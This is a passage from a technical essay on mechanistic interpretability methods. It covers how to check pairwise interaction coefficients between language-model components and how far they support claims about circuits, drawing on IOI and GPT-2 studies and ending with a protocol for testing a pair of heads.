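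The most direct check is to differentiate the classifier itself. If its activation functions are smooth, 32 Hessian-vector products give the exact coefficients for all 496 pairs in a jet with 32 particles. Exact derivatives describe a single point, though, while a KAN fitted to noisy perturbations describes the response over a wider region. For a fair comparison at that scale, a researcher can apply Stein's lemma twice and estimate the smoothed coefficient from the same perturbations without any surrogate:

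$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_2}{\sigma^4}\,F(a+\varepsilon)\right],$$

where $a$ is the intact jet and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each input. With 50,000 perturbations, the sampling error in $\sigma^2$ times the coefficient, which is the pair's typical contribution, is about 0.4% of the output's standard deviation. Subtracting a linear fit first makes it smaller.

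Neither derivative is available for internal components that a researcher can only switch on or off. The equivalent check is to choose some pairs and triples before fitting, ablate the components within each group in every combination, and compare the measured finite interactions with the surrogate's. This tests interactions separately from the linear effects that dominate $R^2$. Refitting the KAN with new seeds, grids and penalties would then show which of the remaining coefficients are stable, but it would not detect a bias shared by every fit.

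## From a local approximation to a claim about a component's role

Suppose a researcher computes a large interaction coefficient for two attention heads on the IOI task and concludes that the heads work together to choose the right name. The coefficient describes one output metric at one reference point, under one kind of replacement. Reaching the conclusion takes five premises:

1. The computed number matches the true derivative or difference.
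2. It predicts the effect of changes large enough to matter.
3. Changing the components leaves the network in a meaningful state.
4. The number holds across prompts and reference points.
5. Predicting the output is enough to identify the mechanism.

### Whether the number is accurate

An interaction is often a small difference between larger numbers, so small errors can swamp it. One way to check a derivative at the intact model is to lower both switches by a small step $h$ and compute

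$$\frac{F(1,1) - F(1-h,1) - F(1,1-h) + F(1-h,1-h)}{h^2}.$$

With $h = 0.1$, the division multiplies every error by 100. If each of the four runs is off by up to 0.001, the result can be off by 0.4.

Errors in practice can be much larger than that. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 on/off combinations of 12 MLP neurons at a time in small language models. In 16-bit arithmetic, repeating an intervention with a different batch size and no cached values changed the result by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Yavuz therefore ignored any interaction smaller than three times this noise.

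Approximate methods add their own errors. Attribution patching can misestimate a head's effect even after a second-order correction, and a surrogate that predicts ablations well can have the wrong derivatives. But this premise is the easiest of the five to check, because a researcher can measure a short list of pairs exactly. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, so a few exact measurements removed most of it, at least for single effects. The natural test for a coefficient from backpropagation is to compare it with the formula above in 32-bit arithmetic, using two values of $h$.

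### Whether the change is large enough to matter

A derivative describes an arbitrarily small change. If the coefficient had the same value $c$ everywhere, lowering both switches by a fraction $t$ would add an interaction term of $c\,t^2$ to the metric. With $c = -2$, this term is −0.02 for a 10% reduction and −2 for a complete ablation. The second figure is an extrapolation from the local derivative and can be badly wrong. In the earlier tanh example, the coefficient at the intact model was almost zero, but the finite interaction was −0.99.

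A researcher can measure the joint ablation of a single pair directly with four runs, so extrapolation is tempting mainly when screening thousands of pairs. To test the extrapolation on a sample of pairs, the researcher can reduce both heads by a fraction $t$ of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and divide each measured interaction by $t^2$. If the ratio stays roughly constant, the local coefficient is a good guide to larger changes.

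How large a change must be to matter depends on the claim. Yavuz asked several models "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and they correctly answered "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character's name changed the answer to "Simba". Copying four of the 12 was enough in Qwen3-1.7B, but it took eight in Llama-3.2-1B. The answer changes once the total effect exceeds the original gap between the two logits, so the narrower the gap, the smaller an interaction can be and still decide the answer.

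### Whether the network is still in a meaningful state

Shah and colleagues warn that ablation shifts activations rather than removing a component. They designed COAR only to predict the effect of that shift. Joint ablation makes the problem worse because later layers receive two unusual activations at once, in a combination that may never occur on real text.

The choice of replacement activation can reverse a conclusion. In one of Yavuz's experiments, Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large zero-ablation effects and replaced their activations in several ways.

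| Replacement for the 12 activations | Drop in the margin between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

These neurons' activations hardly vary across questions, typically differing from their averages on other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that later layers rely on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about the particular question. The usual checks didn't reveal this, since ablating random neurons had no effect, the selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the results held for rephrased questions.

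Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a component at all. Its result here isn't simply wrong, because the network does depend on the constant signal. Replacing the activation with one from another prompt tests whether the component's response to this prompt matters. Supporting a claim about the component's role in choosing an answer requires this second test.

The replacement also affects how whole circuits score. A circuit is a subset of components and connections meant to account for a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026) used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components (edges) and averages the slope over several points. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, a circuit with 371 of the model's 528 components scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test, but 0.35 when zeros replaced everything outside the circuit.

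Replacing activations with ones from another prompt can also cause problems. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used activations from prompts with a few key words changed. On IOI, replacing everything in the model did less damage than replacing only the known circuit, possibly because a fully replaced network just processes the other prompt, while a partly replaced one has to combine conflicting signals. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

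Yavuz found evidence of such disruption in the Lion King experiment and others like it. Copying activations from the matching question reduced the gap between the answers by 152% to 189% of its original size in the three models, enough to reverse it. Copying them from an unrelated question still reduced the gap by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on the content the researcher had in mind.

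The test for a pair of heads is to repeat the joint ablation with at least two kinds of replacement, and with activations from an unrelated source prompt as a control. The replacement activations for both heads should come from the same source prompt, so that the combination is one the network produces.

### Whether the result holds across prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each component's importance as a statistical estimate. In GPT-2 small, they measured each edge's effect by exact patching and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, the version of attribution patching that uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

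They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and a task that requires predicting a later year. They measured the similarity between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index |
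|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Varying the method could change the circuit even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama, some variants of the method gave circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.07 to 0.09 relative to the most typical circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

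These results show that lists of top edges are unstable, but the average effect of a single edge can still be precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The lists are unstable because tiny changes can move borderline edges across the cut-off. Some of the circuits were also very small. Those in the comparison of methods on IOI had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two circuits that share six of their seven edges have a Jaccard index of 0.75, which is below the suggested threshold.

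Better estimators may help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that CEAP gave circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the dataset was resampled. It also reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so an average over templates may describe none of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation method, metric and prompt wording. The resulting circuits were still more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42 for the random ones. The study covers only one model and one task.

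None of these studies measured the stability of pair coefficients. A researcher can do so by choosing a pair on one set of prompts and measuring its coefficient on another. Using separate sets matters because a pair chosen for its large coefficient will tend to have a smaller one on new data.

### Whether the result holds at other reference points

The state of the rest of the network can reverse the sign of an interaction. For example, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found three edges in GPT-2 that form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head near the end of the model, and then to the output. They removed these edges from the full model.

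| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

With the third edge in place, the finite interaction of the first two is 100 − 99.9 − 99.9 + 31.3 = −68.5 percentage points. With it removed, the interaction is 99.8 − 31.6 − 31.4 + 31.2 = +68.0 points. The first two edges look redundant in the intact network and jointly necessary without the third. This is the earlier "at least two of three" pattern in a real language model. An index that averaged the two backgrounds equally would be close to zero.

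Accuracy depends only on which name has the higher logit, so this threshold could create part of the pattern. But if each removal lowered the logit difference by the same amount, the third removal should have reduced accuracy further, and it didn't. Repeating the measurement with the logit difference would show how much of the reversal comes from the metric. More generally, a claim about a pair should specify the background, and the researcher should repeat the measurement after switching off the components most likely to affect the result.

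### Whether prediction identifies the mechanism

Even perfect predictions may be consistent with several mechanisms. OR and backup, for example, had identical on/off tables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternatives in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

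They also started from proposed algorithms and looked for them in the network. This approach draws on causal abstraction, which holds that an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations. To test a match, the researcher runs both on one input, replaces the variable and its matching activations with their values from a second input (an interchange intervention), and compares the outputs. Two different algorithms passed every such test, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to neurons.

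Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks had fewer. Language models perform many tasks, so the counts from a toy network may not carry over. But Chen and colleagues also found more than one explanation in GPT-2. Two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each solved IOI with 100% accuracy when everything else was replaced with zeros. They shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random subnetworks of those sizes would.

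Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to implement a task. However, their method chose edges by optimising for accuracy, and over 96% of edges were off during the test. A subnetwork that solves the task in that setting may not be how the intact model solves it. If two such subnetworks both contribute in the intact model, they are parts of a redundant mechanism rather than rival explanations.

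Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't justify saying that a head performs a particular function. For such claims, they suggest stricter forms of causal abstraction, which account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

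Shi and colleagues proposed three statistical tests for circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. In the independence test, the network's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges added at random. They applied these tests to four circuits from the literature and two from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights.

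| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Predicting a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI circuit still matched the model significantly better than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's edges, so it captures something real about the model. Its failure on minimality is hard to interpret because the test removes edges one at a time. An edge counts as unnecessary if another edge can do the same job, so even an accurate description of a redundant mechanism would fail the test.

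### Three strengths of claim

Some claims need only a few of the five premises.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A small change | Weakening head A slightly makes head B matter more | A checked derivative, averaged over stated prompts |
| An ablation | Ablating both heads costs 1.5 logits more than the single effects predict | Exact joint ablation on new prompts, with a stated replacement |
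| A function | Both heads supply the correct name | The ablation evidence, tests of what each head reads and writes, and tests of rival explanations |

Small changes keep the network close to normal operation, so they largely avoid the problem of unusual activations, but they may provide little information about the effects of large changes. Complete ablation measures the effect of a large change directly but can produce unusual activations. A researcher who claims only that a certain ablation has a certain effect doesn't need the ablated network to be realistic or the mechanism to be unique.

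A claim about function needs all five premises, as well as evidence that interaction coefficients don't contain. Wang and colleagues named the IOI name movers partly because these heads attend to the correct name and tend to copy it. Given that evidence, an interaction can show how much the answer depends on having at least one of those heads. The phrase "work together" is too vague for a claim about function because it could mean that both heads are necessary, that either is sufficient, or that one feeds the other.

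### When first-order scores are enough

Many researchers only want to know which components matter most, and one score per component is often enough for that. Zhang and Wang point out that interactions affect the results of patching components together but not the ranking of components patched one at a time.

Yavuz's exhaustive measurements give this view some support. In the experiments with questions like the Lion King one, the rescaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation across subsets in a typical group. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits with 5% of a model's edges, chosen by EAP-IG, had a median faithfulness of 0.90, where 1 means matching the full model, and that none of the 69 circuits scored below 0.3.

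However, the choice of first-order method matters. With EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, and four did no better than the fully ablated model on the kind of data used to find them. Zhang and colleagues note that good single-component scores also don't guarantee a good circuit, because testing a circuit changes many components at once.

Yavuz's count may also understate interaction. The selection favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The count could also miss many small interactions. Subsets typically had about 20% less effect than their neurons' individual effects predicted. If the neurons are alike, an interaction worth roughly 1% of the group's effect in each of its 66 pairs would be enough to cause this shortfall, but too small to reach the threshold, which was at least 5%.

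Aghilar and colleagues found IOI heads that a first-order ranking would miss. One name mover head and one previous-token head had single effects of only −0.05 and −0.02 logits, but added 0.53 and 0.44 logits in the most favourable of 512 backgrounds. Choosing the most favourable background inflates these values, but they can still be used to find combinations worth testing on new prompts.

First-order scores are therefore a reasonable way to shortlist components, especially if they average slopes along a path. The shortlist should also include some low-scoring components, or a later search for interactions will miss redundant pairs.

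### A protocol for one pair of heads

Suppose a researcher suspects that heads A and B in GPT-2 small both supply the correct name on IOI, and that either one alone is nearly enough. Head B is in a later layer. Before measuring anything, the researcher chooses the logit difference as the metric, takes both replacement activations from one prompt with unrelated names, and predicts a negative interaction. The numbers below are invented.

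**Several reference points.** One Hessian-vector product per point gives the pair's coefficient, with all other heads on.

| Setting of A and B | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 (intact) | −0.2 |
| ¾, ¾ | −0.5 |
| ¾, ¼ | −1.6 |
| ¼, ¾ | −1.7 |
| ¼, ¼ | −2.2 |

The last four points are the centres of the four quarters of the square of settings. Their average, −1.5, estimates the finite interaction.

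**Exact joint ablation.** The metric is 3.0 in the intact model, 2.8 without A, 2.7 without B and 1.0 without either, so the interaction is 3.0 − 2.8 − 2.7 + 1.0 = −1.5. This agrees with the average. Using the intact coefficient alone would have given −0.2. If the interaction didn't match the average, either the coefficient would be changing too abruptly for four points to capture, or the two calculations would be implementing the switches differently.

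The researcher repeats the four runs on at least 100 held-out prompts with new names and analyses each template separately. The report should give the average interaction, a bootstrap interval and the share of prompts with a negative interaction. The researcher also repeats the measurement with mean ablation and with the main backup heads switched off.

The logit difference falls if the correct name's logit falls or the wrong name's logit rises. The researcher therefore also uses a second metric, the correct name's logit minus the average logit of names that aren't in the prompt. If the interaction nearly vanishes in this metric, it mainly affects the wrong name's logit, and the proposed function is probably wrong.

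The earlier test can distinguish between the two rival explanations, OR and a backup. The researcher ablates A and holds B at its intact activation. A metric near 2.8 indicates OR, and one near 1.0 indicates a backup. To test what information the heads carry, the researcher replaces both activations with ones from a prompt whose answer is "Anna". If the heads supply the name itself, the logit of "Anna" should rise. Using activations from a prompt with the same names in the same roles but different wording should change little.

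Finally, the researcher runs the same code on a network whose mechanism is already known. If the method gives the wrong sign on that network, its results on GPT-2 are probably unreliable.

### Tests on models with known structure

Tracr models are the simplest choice for that last step because their programs specify what each component does. But most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides more realistic models. It contains 86 transformers trained to follow known algorithms, 85 of which come from Tracr programs.

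The training uses interchange interventions. It replaces a variable in the program and the matching component in the transformer with their values from a second input, and penalises any difference between their outputs. It also replaces components that have no role in the program and penalises any change in the output. For the main models, training continued until the transformer passed both checks on all validation data.

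Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods for finding circuits. EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. This is further evidence that a good first-order method can find the right components.

No published study appears to have tested interaction scores for pairs of components on InterpBench or Tracr models. In the nearest test, Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on functions with known structure. On a function of eight inputs, their estimates of positive pair interactions correlated at 0.91 with the true values. But that test measured interactions between inputs, which a researcher can change independently, whereas one internal component may feed into another.

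Testing pair scores on InterpBench would require some care. Its models are trained by replacing one variable or component at a time, so two components outside the program could still jointly affect the output. A researcher should first check that joint replacements have the same effect in the transformer as in the program. The benchmark's IOI model is also unsuitable for testing pairs of heads, because it assigns each step of the algorithm to a whole layer.

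A direct test could use new programs with four kinds of component pairs: the two are unrelated, both are necessary, either is sufficient, or one feeds the other. Running each joint replacement in the program would give the correct finite interaction for every pair. Researchers could then measure how often each method gets the interaction's sign right, how well it ranks the pairs, and whether it confuses pairs where one component feeds the other with pairs where both are necessary.
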